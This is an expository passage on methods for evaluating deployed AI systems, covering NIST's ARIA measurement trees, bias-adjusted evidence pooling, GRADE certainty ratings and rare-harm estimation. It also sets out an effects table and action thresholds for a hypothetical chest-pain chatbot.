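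Suppose a tree has two constructs, one with measurements of 1 and 3 and the other with measurements of 2 and 2. If every node is the mean of the nodes directly below it, both constructs and the whole tree score 2. If every node is the maximum instead, the constructs score 3 and 2, and the tree scores 3. The data are the same in both cases, so the choice of rule needs as much justification as the choice of questions.

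### The ARIA pilot

NIST used measurement trees in the pilot of its programme ARIA, short for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI. As Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report, five organisations submitted seven applications. There were three tasks: discussing a TV series without spoilers, planning meals around someone's diet, and planning a trip. NIST tested the applications in three ways:

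- **Scripted tests** sent fixed prompts, such as a request for a barbecue recipe that takes account of a nut allergy.
- **Adversarial testers** tried to make the application break its rules, for example by getting it to reveal a plot twist.
- **Field testers** used the application for the task as an ordinary person might.

According to NIST (2025), seven annotators labelled 508 of the resulting dialogues. The adversarial and field testers also filled in questionnaires.

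This was a staged test of applications, not live monitoring. The field testers were told to imagine that they wanted to plan a trip or a meal. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) calls these conditions "quasi-real world". The tasks also stood in for more serious ones. Keeping spoilers secret represented protecting private or dangerous information, but an application could be good at one and poor at the other. The scores therefore don't show how often the applications fail their real customers.

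The pilot's index, the Contextual Robustness Index, runs from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk. In the pilot it covered only validity and reliability, roughly whether an application does what it is meant to do. NIST published trees for three applications, and took the highest of the three test scores as the overall score. The last row below shows what the mean would have been:

| | A: trip planning | B: TV without spoilers | C: meal planning |
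|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted tests | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Adversarial testers | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testers | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Maximum (published)** | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |
| **Mean** | **1.99** | **3.38** | **4.16** |

NIST warns that comparisons across the columns are not meaningful, because each column is a different application doing a different task. The scores therefore don't show that A is the best application and C the worst, because planning meals around allergies may be harder than planning a trip. Greenberg and colleagues add that the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty, so the trees are better for describing one application than for ranking several.

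Two trees often have no clear order, even with the same task. Under Greenberg and colleagues' definition, one tree ranks below another only if it scores no higher at every node. A scores lower than B in all three kinds of test, but its field testers rated its accuracy worse (3.33, versus 1.67 for B), so neither tree would rank below the other.

### Choosing the summary rule

Taking the maximum makes sense when one weakness is enough to cause harm. Srivastava and Sah use it for this reason in their measure of automation, which combines who makes the decision, how easily people can override it and how fast they notice a failure. A good score on one of these can't make up for a bad score on another.

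But the maximum doesn't change when the lower scores improve. If C's developers halved its risk with both adversarial and field testers, its overall score would still be 6.30. Random error also biases the maximum upward. Suppose an application's true risk is 4 in all three kinds of test, and each measured score has a standard error of 1. The mean of the three scores will be 4 on average, while the highest will average about 4.8. The more a test's score varies by chance, the more often it will be the highest, so the test with the smallest sample can easily determine the overall score.

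The mean has the opposite weakness, because good results can hide a bad one. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason to publish a tree instead of one overall score. But most of the lower nodes in the pilot's trees are themselves means. A's 0.72 on the scripted tests is the mean of its scores on five annotation questions, which were 0, 0, 3.00, 0 and 0.62. The 3.00 is for breaking the application's rules, which some readers would consider the most important of the five.

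Rules deep in a tree can also change the overall score. NIST used the median for field testers' questionnaires. B scored 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying, 1.67 for inaccuracy and 0 for revealing spoilers, so its median was 5.00. If NIST had used the mean, 3.33, B's field-testing score would have fallen from 4.29 to 3.46, its overall score would have been 3.55, and adversarial testing would have replaced field testing as its biggest weakness. The five answers are more informative than either the median or the mean, because they suggest that B may have avoided spoilers by not telling people much.

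No rule is best for every purpose. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) compares ways of summarising how uncertain an AI agent was over the steps of a task. Using the uncertainty at the last step worked best for retrieval and interactive tasks, and using the mean over all steps worked best for coding. The researchers could check each rule against whether the agent had succeeded, but the ARIA pilot had no such outcome, so its choice of rule rests on judgement.

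### What is behind C's score

C's overall score of 6.30 comes entirely from the scripted tests, and Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores there come from small samples. The NIST report lists only eight scripted prompts for meal planning. The same application scored just 2.03 on the field testers' questionnaires. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap:

- Users missed problems that annotators noticed.
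- C copes badly with single automated prompts.
- The scripted tests don't reflect how people really plan meals.

The published tree provides some evidence on this, because annotators also labelled the field testers' conversations. On the five questions they answered for both kinds of dialogue, their scores average 6.30 for the scripted tests and 2.84 for the field tests. Most of the gap remains when annotators judge both, so the first explanation is less likely to be the main one, although users may still have missed a few problems.

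The tree can't separate the other two explanations, but the team could by giving C the field testers' opening messages as single automated prompts. If C did well on those, the scripted prompts would probably be the problem.

Small samples would matter less if the tree showed an uncertainty interval for every node. An evaluator could compute these intervals with a cluster bootstrap, resampling whole testers together with their dialogues. Greenberg and colleagues are considering bootstrapping among other methods. With eight prompts, the interval for C's scripted tests would probably be wide, and it would cover only the kinds of prompt that NIST wrote.

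### Pooling sources with known biases

When two sources estimate the same quantity, the usual method is to give more weight to the more precise one. This works badly if the more precise source is also more biased, since a large sample doesn't correct a bias. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, describe a way to adjust for bias first:

1. Define the question exactly.
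2. For each study, describe an ideal version with no flaws in how the researchers carried it out.
3. Compare the real study with the ideal one to find internal biases, such as dropout.
4. Compare the ideal study with the question to find external biases, such as participants who differ from the people of interest.
5. Estimate the size of each bias and how uncertain that estimate is.

The calculation is then short:

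adjusted estimate = estimate − expected bias

adjusted variance = sampling variance + variance of the bias

weight = 1 / adjusted variance

Suppose the chatbot team wants to know how many people wait after getting advice that misses an emergency. In a questionnaire, 40% say they waited, with a standard error of 4 points. In a larger study with staged emergencies, 60% say they would wait, with a standard error of 3 points. The team thinks the questionnaire is about 5 points too low, give or take 5, because some of those who waited became too ill to answer. It thinks the staged study is about 10 points too high, give or take 8, because nobody in it is in pain or afraid. (The "give or take" figures are standard deviations.)

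| | Questionnaire | Staged study | Pooled estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without adjustment** | 40% | 60% | 53% (48% to 58%) |
| Weight | 36% | 64% | |
| **With adjustment** | 45% | 50% | 47% (37% to 57%) |
| Weight | 64% | 36% | |

The adjustment moves the two estimates closer together and more than doubles the width of the interval. It also gives the questionnaire most of the weight, because the team is less sure how biased the staged study is. The method is Bayesian because it expresses the team's beliefs about bias as probabilities. A full Bayesian analysis could also include what the team believed about waiting before it saw either result.

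Turner and colleagues tried the method on eight comparative studies of an injection for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood, just one of which was a randomised trial. The adjustment moved the combined estimate only about 10% further from no effect but almost tripled its variance, so the unadjusted analysis had greatly understated the uncertainty.

One objection to this method is that the biases are guesses. In *Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative*, which applies the method, four assessors with statistical expertise judged the internal biases and four subject specialists judged the external ones. After a discussion, each assessor separately marked a range that they thought was twice as likely to contain the true bias as not. Others can then criticise these guesses, but Villner and Bottai warn that if the experts are wrong, the adjusted result will contain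 their mistakes.

A team should therefore test how much its conclusion depends on the guesses. The pooled figure would be 50% if the staged study were not biased on average, and 43% if it were 20 points too high. Both figures support much the same decision about the chatbot. Ignoring the bias amounts to guessing that it is zero, which is usually a worse guess.

A simpler approach is to give weaker studies less weight. Villner and Bottai describe a scheme that gives randomised trials a weight of 1, registry studies 0.5 and case series 0.2. But if every source is biased in the same direction, no set of weights will remove the bias. In the example, a team that knows the staged study's estimate is too high should lower that estimate as well as the study's weight.

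The formulas also assume that the sources' biases are unrelated. If the same misunderstanding affects both sources, the pooled interval will be too narrow. Adding evidence can also make predictions worse. In one comparison in *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents*, adding up a signal from every step of an agent's work predicted failure less well than using only feedback from its tools, because uninformative steps accumulated in long tasks.

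Pooling makes sense only if the adjusted results are reasonably close. If the share who wait were 15% in one source and 80% in another, an average of 47% might not be accurate for any group. Turner and colleagues' full method includes a term for disagreement that remains after the adjustment, and a large value suggests that the assessors have missed a bias.

### One score or many

Supporters of composite scores can point out that someone always has to combine the results. An operator with 40 separate measures must still decide whether to release an update. Without a stated rule, a manager will weigh the measures privately and may give more weight to those that favour the update. A published formula lets others see the weights and object to them. One score is also easier to follow over time, and averaging several noisy measures of the same thing can give a more reliable result than any one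 of them.

The case for reporting only the components is that the weights are often value judgements that look like measurements. Suppose the old version of the chatbot scores 2 for safety risk and 6 for unhelpfulness, and the new version scores 4 and 3, where lower is better. With equal weights, the new version has the better combined score, 3.5 against 4. If safety gets two-thirds of the weight, the old version does better, 3.33 against 3.67. The order changes when safety has 60% of the weight, and testing can't establish whether safety should have more or less weight than that.

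Composite scores can also hide which users are worse off. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that averages can conceal poor results in particular areas, and cites a benchmark in which some models led the overall ranking but none did best in every scenario. If a chatbot improves for most users but gets worse for speakers of one dialect, its average score may well rise. A company that wants a higher score may also work on whatever is cheapest to improve.

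ARIA is a compromise between the two positions. In *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* (GovCIO Media & Research), NIST's Mark Przybocki said that a single number is often not enough, but that evaluators can zoom out from the tree to get a high-level score.

In Schwartz, Waters and colleagues' original design, the top of the tree is a list of scores, one for each kind of risk, rather than a single number.

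NIST has since published more guidance for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, describes a four-stage method for combining several test events into a customised assessment. In September, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. Customised assessments will probably suit each organisation better, but if two hospitals choose different tests and weights, their overall scores won't be comparable, even if both run from 0 to 10.

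For most deployed systems, the evaluation team should publish the component results and add a composite score only for a narrow purpose, such as comparing versions of the same chatbot. The team should fix the weights before it sees the results, then recalculate the score with several other reasonable weights. If the other weights change which version scores highest, a named person should choose the version and explain the choice. The team should also set limits that apply regardless of the composite score. For example, it could block any chatbot update that raises the rate of missed emergencies, even if users find the update much more helpful.

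## Writing one account of benefits and harms

The chest-pain team now has results from tests, stored conversations, interviews, a trial and call records, and the operator has to decide what to do. The team should put the benefits and harms relevant to this decision in one table, because a busy manager given separate reports may read only the one on benefits.

Drug regulators have a good model for reporting benefits and harms together. The European Medicines Agency's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2014) describes the "effects table", which the agency developed to summarise what a new medicine does. The example table covers vandetanib, a cancer drug. The median time before the cancer progressed or the patient died was 30.5 months with the drug and 19.3 with a placebo. However, 10.8% of patients on the drug had severe diarrhoea, compared with 2.0% on the placebo. A column beside the figures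 lists doubts, such as the short follow-up for a drug people may take for a long time.

Reviewers of medical research use a similar format. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, allow at most seven outcomes per table and tell reviewers to start choosing them, including harms, when they plan the review. A limit like this stops the team from hiding a serious harm among thirty minor effects. If a chatbot has too many important effects for one table, the team can write a separate table for each decision.

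### The table

The table below uses invented figures for the health chatbot. It assumes 200,000 conversations about chest pain a year, 10,000 of them with someone who is having an emergency. The comparison condition is the same area without the chatbot, where some people would phone the nurse line and most would have no help.

| Effect, and on whom | Direction | Size against the comparison | Range | Certainty | Source | What would change the entry |
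|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Users with an emergency** reach hospital in time | Gain | 80% instead of 69%, or 1,100 more people a year | 300 to 1,900 more | Moderate | Staged rollout in random order; hospital records | Results for the current version |
| **Users with harmless pain** avoid a trip to hospital | Gain | 6,000 fewer trips a year | 1,000 to 11,000 fewer | Low | Questionnaires from users and non-users | A randomised comparison |
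| **Users with an emergency** wait after advice that was not urgent enough | Loss | 480 people a year, minus those who would have waited anyway | 320 to 640 before that subtraction | Low | Stored conversations; questionnaire two days later | An estimate of how many would have waited anyway |
| **Users** get advice to take a dangerous dose of a medicine | Loss | No cases in 3,000 conversations | 0 to 200 a year | Low | Clinicians' review of a random sample | One confirmed case, or 27,000 more conversations without one |
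| **Nurse-line callers who never use the chatbot** hang up before anyone answers | Loss | 1,800 more calls than in the year before launch | 0 to 1,800 because of the chatbot | High that it happened, low that the chatbot caused it | Call records | The clinic's reasons for cutting staff |
| **Users under 18** | Unknown | Not measured | Unknown | No evidence | None | A study with consent from teenagers and parents |

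Some of these effects overlap. The share of people who reach hospital in time already reflects those who wait after bad advice, so subtracting 480 from 1,100 would count the same delays twice. Slides from the EMA list double counting as a common fault in effects tables. In their example, the table for an arthritis drug has one row for patients in remission and another for patients with low disease activity, although everyone in remission also has low disease activity.

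The row for users under 18 contains no findings, but leaving it out would suggest that the team had found no problem. It also helps to be specific about what is uncertain. *A model structure for describing uncertainties in benefit-risk assessment* (2025) examines 263 uncertainties in 64 of EMA's reports on cancer drugs and proposes that each entry give the cause of the uncertainty, what it concerns, what kind of doubt it is, and how the assessors will deal with it. The entry for users under 18 might read: "Our logs exclude users under 18, so we have too little information to judge whether the advice is safe for them. Until we have studied this, the chatbot will pass them to a nurse." The format is a sensible checklist but largely untested, because the researchers discussed it with only two experienced assessors.

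### Grading certainty

The certainty column borrows from GRADE, a system that more than 100 organisations use to rate medical evidence, including the World Health Organization. A GRADE rating expresses how confident we can be that an estimate is close to the true effect. The four levels are high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from other comparisons starts at low. Assessors then look for reasons to move it:

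| Reason | Example for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| **Lower:** risk of bias | People who became seriously ill did not answer the questionnaire |
| **Lower:** inconsistency | Delays fell in one district and rose in another, and nobody knows why |
| **Lower:** indirectness | Participants acted out emergencies, or used last year's version |
| **Lower:** imprecision | The interval runs from a clear gain to a clear loss |
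| **Lower:** publication bias | The operator has published two of its five trials |
| **Raise:** large effect | Users are six times as likely as similar non-users to reach hospital in time |
| **Raise:** dose-response | The more users a clinic passes to nurses, the shorter its delays |
| **Raise:** bias that works against the finding | The chatbot's users were sicker than non-users but still did better |

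A serious problem lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest raising the rating by one level if a well-conducted study finds that the risk at least roughly doubles or halves, and by two levels for a fivefold change. They reason that a hidden difference between the groups is unlikely to produce an effect that large.

A dose-response pattern is easy to misread. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but smoking caused the cancer and heavier smokers drank more coffee. The link between heavy ChatGPT use and worse well-being in the OpenAI and MIT study could have a similar explanation, so it would be a mistake to raise the rating of this evidence just because the heaviest users did worst.

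Some harms can be established without a comparison group. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Within 30 days, 1.64 per 1,000 were hospitalised for bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 for a perforated bowel. These injuries are very rare without the procedure, so the study gives high-certainty evidence of harm even without a control group. Similarly, only a chatbot's users can get a wrong dose from it, so a careful review of conversations can establish how often this happens. But people who don't use a chatbot also delay going to hospital, so counting delays among users is not enough to show that the chatbot caused them.

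The ratings in the chatbot's table follow from these rules. The estimate for reaching hospital in time starts at high because the order of the rollout was random, and drops to moderate because the operator has since updated the chatbot. The two estimates that depend on questionnaires stay at low. The entry on dangerous doses starts at high but drops two levels for imprecision, because its range extends to ten times the 20 cases a year that the team had decided would be serious.

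A rating also needs to specify the claim it applies to, because we may be sure that an effect exists but unsure whether it is large enough to matter. In *Core GRADE 2*, assessors choose which of these claims to rate before they judge precision. Similarly, the nurse-line entry has two ratings because call records show that more callers hung up, but not why.

As in the impact assessment, two people should rate each row separately. They will sometimes disagree, because GRADE still relies on judgement. Guyatt and colleagues found that some reviews treat a study as high-risk if it has one serious flaw while others require three, and they doubt that anyone can establish the right number. AI systems also change much faster than drugs do, so the team should record which version each rating applies to and reconsider the rating after a major update.

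### When no one has seen a harm

In the table, clinicians reviewed 3,000 conversations and found no dangerous doses. This doesn't mean that the risk is zero. As with repeated test runs, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the true rate is *p*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

upper limit = 3 / n

This is the **rule of three**. For 3,000 conversations, the upper limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, there could be up to 200 cases in the chatbot's 200,000 chest-pain conversations, and up to 1,000 in a million uses. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, clinicians would have to review 30,000 conversations without finding a case.

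The upper limit is the highest rate reasonably compatible with the data, so it is usually too high as a forecast. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5*n*) as a single best estimate, or about 27 cases a year here. They also warn that multiplying several upper limits together compounds the pessimism. The team should use the upper limit to decide whether it has looked hard enough, and the single best estimate when it needs one input to a longer calculation.

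The rule assumes that the conversations are a random sample, that each could have contained the harm, and that the reviewers would have recognised it. If only 150 of the 3,000 users asked about medicines, the upper limit for those users is 3/150, or 2%. If reviewers spot only 80% of dangerous doses, the limit for all conversations rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

Repeating a test only a few times is especially misleading. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that 81.7% of its prompt-model combinations produced no failures in three attempts. But a combination that fails 63% of the time would pass all three attempts about one time in 20. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that many more queries produced a harmful answer when the researchers kept sampling. It proposes a method for estimating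 these rare failures with fewer samples.

Medical reviewers sometimes accept zero events as strong evidence. In a table on compression stockings for long flights, none of 2,821 participants developed a blood clot in the lungs, and Schünemann and colleagues note that the certainty could count as high if the studies checked for clots properly. This is reasonable for one traveller deciding whether to wear stockings. But by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one clot per 940 people, or just over 1,000 clots among a million travellers. An operator with a million users likewise has to consider the total harm across all of them.

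Once a few failures appear, the team should report the counts and the interval for the difference, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. *PresenceBench* (2026), an evaluation of how language models adapt to a user's state, found 6 safety failures in 72 cases when the models followed an added policy and 1 in 72 without it. The failure rate was 6.9 percentage points higher with the policy, with a 95% interval from 0.6 points lower to 15.7 points higher. The researchers called this a hypothesis to test and didn't claim that the policy was harmful. The result doesn't show that the policy is safe either, because the interval includes an increase of 15 points, which would be serious.

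The definition of a failure can matter as much as the count. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts incidents under three definitions of failure, each time multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. One model, GPT-OSS, produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers. If ordinary queries resembled the test prompts, the broadest definition would add about 61,000 gibberish answers per million queries to the failure count, though few of them would hurt anyone.

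### How an average gain can hide a loss

The table reports that 11 percentage points more users with an emergency reach hospital in time. Suppose the results by dialect look like this:

| Users with an emergency | People a year | In time without the chatbot | In time with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak standard English | 9,000 | 70% (6,300) | 83% (7,470) | 1,170 more |
| Speak another dialect | 1,000 | 60% (600) | 53% (530) | 70 fewer |
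| **All** | **10,000** | **69% (6,900)** | **80% (8,000)** | **1,100 more** |

The average is correct, but dialect speakers are 7 points worse off, perhaps because the chatbot misreads their descriptions of pain. The account should give them their own row. Schünemann and colleagues recommend a separate table when there is good evidence that groups differ. Their example is surgery on the neck artery that supplies the brain. The surgery helps patients with symptoms and severe narrowing but appears to harm those with no symptoms and mild narrowing.

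A study may also include too few people from a group to measure the effect on them precisely. With only 100 dialect speakers in each condition, the 95% interval for the same 7-point loss would run from 21 points worse to 7 points better. The team should then report a possible loss and collect more data on this group. It should choose the groups before it sees the results, just as a trial team names its main outcome in advance.

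Even if the chatbot reduces a risk by the same proportion for everyone, some groups can benefit more than others. Suppose it cuts the risk of arriving late by a quarter. In a remote area where 80% of people arrive late, the share falls by 20 percentage points to 60%, while in a city where 20% arrive late, it falls by 5 points to 15%. For this reason, *Core GRADE 6* has reviewers report absolute as well as relative effects, using starting risks typical of the people concerned.

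### Whether gains can offset losses

If the operator can't fix the dialect problem soon, it has to decide whether the gain to 1,170 people justifies the loss to 70. Statistics can't settle this, and neither can a composite score, because choosing its weights requires already having an answer.

**Cost-benefit analysis** adds up gains and losses, usually in money, and favours the option with the best total. Its usual justification dates from 1939, when, as *Welfare Economics* explains, the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed that a change is an improvement if the people who gain could more than compensate those who lose. His contemporary John Hicks welcomed this as a firmer foundation for the theory of welfare, which would otherwise be only "an interesting ethical postulate".

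The best argument for adding up benefits and harms is that almost every decision affecting many people leaves someone worse off, as Friedman points out in *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics*. If harm to one person were enough to rule out a decision, the operator could neither keep the chatbot nor withdraw it, because withdrawing it would make 1,170 other people arrive too late.

The main difficulty is that the compensation is hypothetical. The 70 people get nothing, and no payment could compensate those who die. Murray Rothbard's essay *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (Mises Institute) argues that any sum of some people's gains and others' losses contains an ethical judgement about how much each person counts. That seems right, so a net figure is never a purely technical finding. Valuing effects in money adds another judgement, because rich people can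 pay more to avoid the same harm.

A **rights-based assessment** holds that gains to others can't offset certain harms. The United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights take this approach. According to the commentary in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 11*, a company may do other things to promote human rights, but this "does not offset a failure to respect human rights" in its own business. An operator that endangered dialect speakers could not make up for that harm by funding a free clinic. The commentary is about a company's other good works, so applying it to gains and losses from the same chatbot is a natural extension.

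The best argument for this view is that it protects people whose losses would always be outweighed by other users' gains. Dialect speakers are a tenth of the users, so a one-point gain for everyone else would more than offset an eight-point loss for them. They have not agreed to this exchange and get nothing from it.

The main difficulty is that people on both sides may have the same right at stake, since the 1,170 also have a claim to timely care. A rule against exposing anyone to a risk of death would forbid ambulances, which sometimes hit pedestrians. A rights-based assessment therefore has to specify which risks are unacceptable and what the operator must do about the others. The UN commentary calls for prevention, mitigation and, where appropriate, remedy, but these duties don't determine how much remaining risk is tolerable.

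The operator should look first for an option that avoids the choice. Here it could pass chest-pain questions from dialect speakers to a nurse and keep the chatbot for everyone else, which preserves nearly all of the gain. If no such option exists, a reasonable approach is to limit the harm any group may suffer and use cost-benefit analysis to choose among the options that respect those limits. The account should list gains and losses separately so readers who reject this approach can apply their own. EMA's *Regulatory and methodological standards to improve benefit-risk evaluation of medicines* (2014) describes a similar process, in which the agency's committee sets out benefits and risks impartially before weighing them.

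### From findings to action

Bogen recommends that evaluators define acceptable results, or the threshold that would cause concern, before they run a test. The operator should also decide in advance what it will do if a result crosses a threshold. For chest pain, the plan might be:

| Finding | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence on an important effect is missing or weak | Warn users about the gap and collect the evidence named in the table | Next review |
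| One confirmed dangerous dose | Block that advice and search for similar cases | 24 hours |
| More than 1 in 1,000 chest-pain conversations lead to a delay after bad advice | Fix the fault; have a nurse call back | Two weeks |
| A group does worse than it would without the chatbot | Pass that group's chest-pain questions to a nurse | One week |
| Users with an emergency arrive no sooner than they would without the chatbot | Stop answering questions about chest pain | One week |
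| Serious harm continues across several topics after these measures | Withdraw the chatbot, with notice and another source of help | Set by a named senior manager |

The plan must also specify whether the central estimate or one end of the interval has to cross the threshold. If the operator acts only when the whole interval is above the threshold, small studies will almost never trigger action, which gives the operator a reason to keep its studies small. For deaths and permanent injuries, it is safer to act when the upper end of the interval crosses the threshold, unless the operator can quickly collect more data. For minor harms, the central estimate is enough. The plan also needs a default action for unknown effects, such as passing users under 18 to a nurse, because otherwise the operator benefits from leaving those effects unstudied.

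Each action has its own drawbacks. In the trial, passing users to a nurse got people to care 35 minutes sooner. But the nurse line now receives 48,000 calls a year, and passing on all 200,000 chest-pain conversations would add about four times that many. Callers already wait 19 minutes on average, so longer waits could easily cancel the benefit. The operator would have to hire nurses first or pass on only the riskiest conversations.

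Thresholds can also be wrong. Bogen advises revisiting them periodically and involving the people affected, because a limit that made sense for a few thousand volunteers may be too loose for a million users. The operator should record the date and reason for every change, so that readers can tell whether it moved a threshold after seeing the result. The first page of the account should give the date of the next review and the events that would prompt an earlier one, such as a new model.

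Bogen cites research showing that companies often fail to act on bad results from their own evaluations. Kim and colleagues propose an assurance method in which assessors return to check whether the organisation followed their recommendations and, if it didn't, find out what prevented it. The next edition of the account should likewise list every earlier action as done, late or dropped.

### Who writes the account, and who can check it

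As with the impact assessment, the operator should supply the data and an outsider should make the judgements. An outside lead author should choose the account's rows, grade the certainty and control the final wording. A representative of the affected people should be able to add a row or publish a dissent.

Outside authors can have conflicts of interest too, because they may soften their findings to win further work. Bogen compares two audits of hiring software. HireVue hired an auditing company and required readers to accept a legal agreement to see the report, and readers could not tell how much HireVue had influenced the wording. Pymetrics worked with academics who published their contract, protocol and budget. It paid their university before they delivered the results, and could remove proprietary information but not change or suppress the findings. Other scholars still criticised the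 apparent conflict of interest, but they could see the terms of the arrangement.

Kim and colleagues disclose that PricewaterhouseCoopers, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, sponsors the centre that funded part of their work on assurance. Readers should know this, though it doesn't make the method wrong. Kim and colleagues also found little willingness to accept outside scrutiny. One expert they interviewed could not imagine any organisation the expert had worked with submitting to it.

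Selective publication is harder to detect than a biased sentence. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and researchers published 37 of those. Of the other 36, researchers left 22 unpublished and published 11 as if they were positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials (48 of 51) appeared positive, while the agency considered only 51% of all the trials positive. An operator that runs many tests and publishes the best ones can create the same impression without stating anything false. It should therefore register each study publicly before starting it, and its account should list every registered study, including those it abandoned.

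To check the account, outsiders need at least:

- the version and dates behind every figure, with the standing instructions and safeguards in force
- the definition and denominator of each outcome
- the sampling method, the model grader's instructions and its error rates against human labels
- the counts for each group, unless they are so small that they could identify someone
- the thresholds, with the dates on which the operator set or changed them
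- the contract with the authors, and any passages the operator asked them to remove

Reports often omit denominators. Schwartz and Waters give the example of an "11% hallucination rate", which rarely comes with an explanation of what the 11% is a share of, or which users and conditions it covers.

The conversations are too private to publish, but the operator can let outside clinicians draw their own sample on a secure system, label it and publish the rate they find. If the operator refuses, the account should say so. Kim and colleagues' overall grades for an AI system include "inadequate access" for this situation, which prevents an assessor from passing a system they could not examine.
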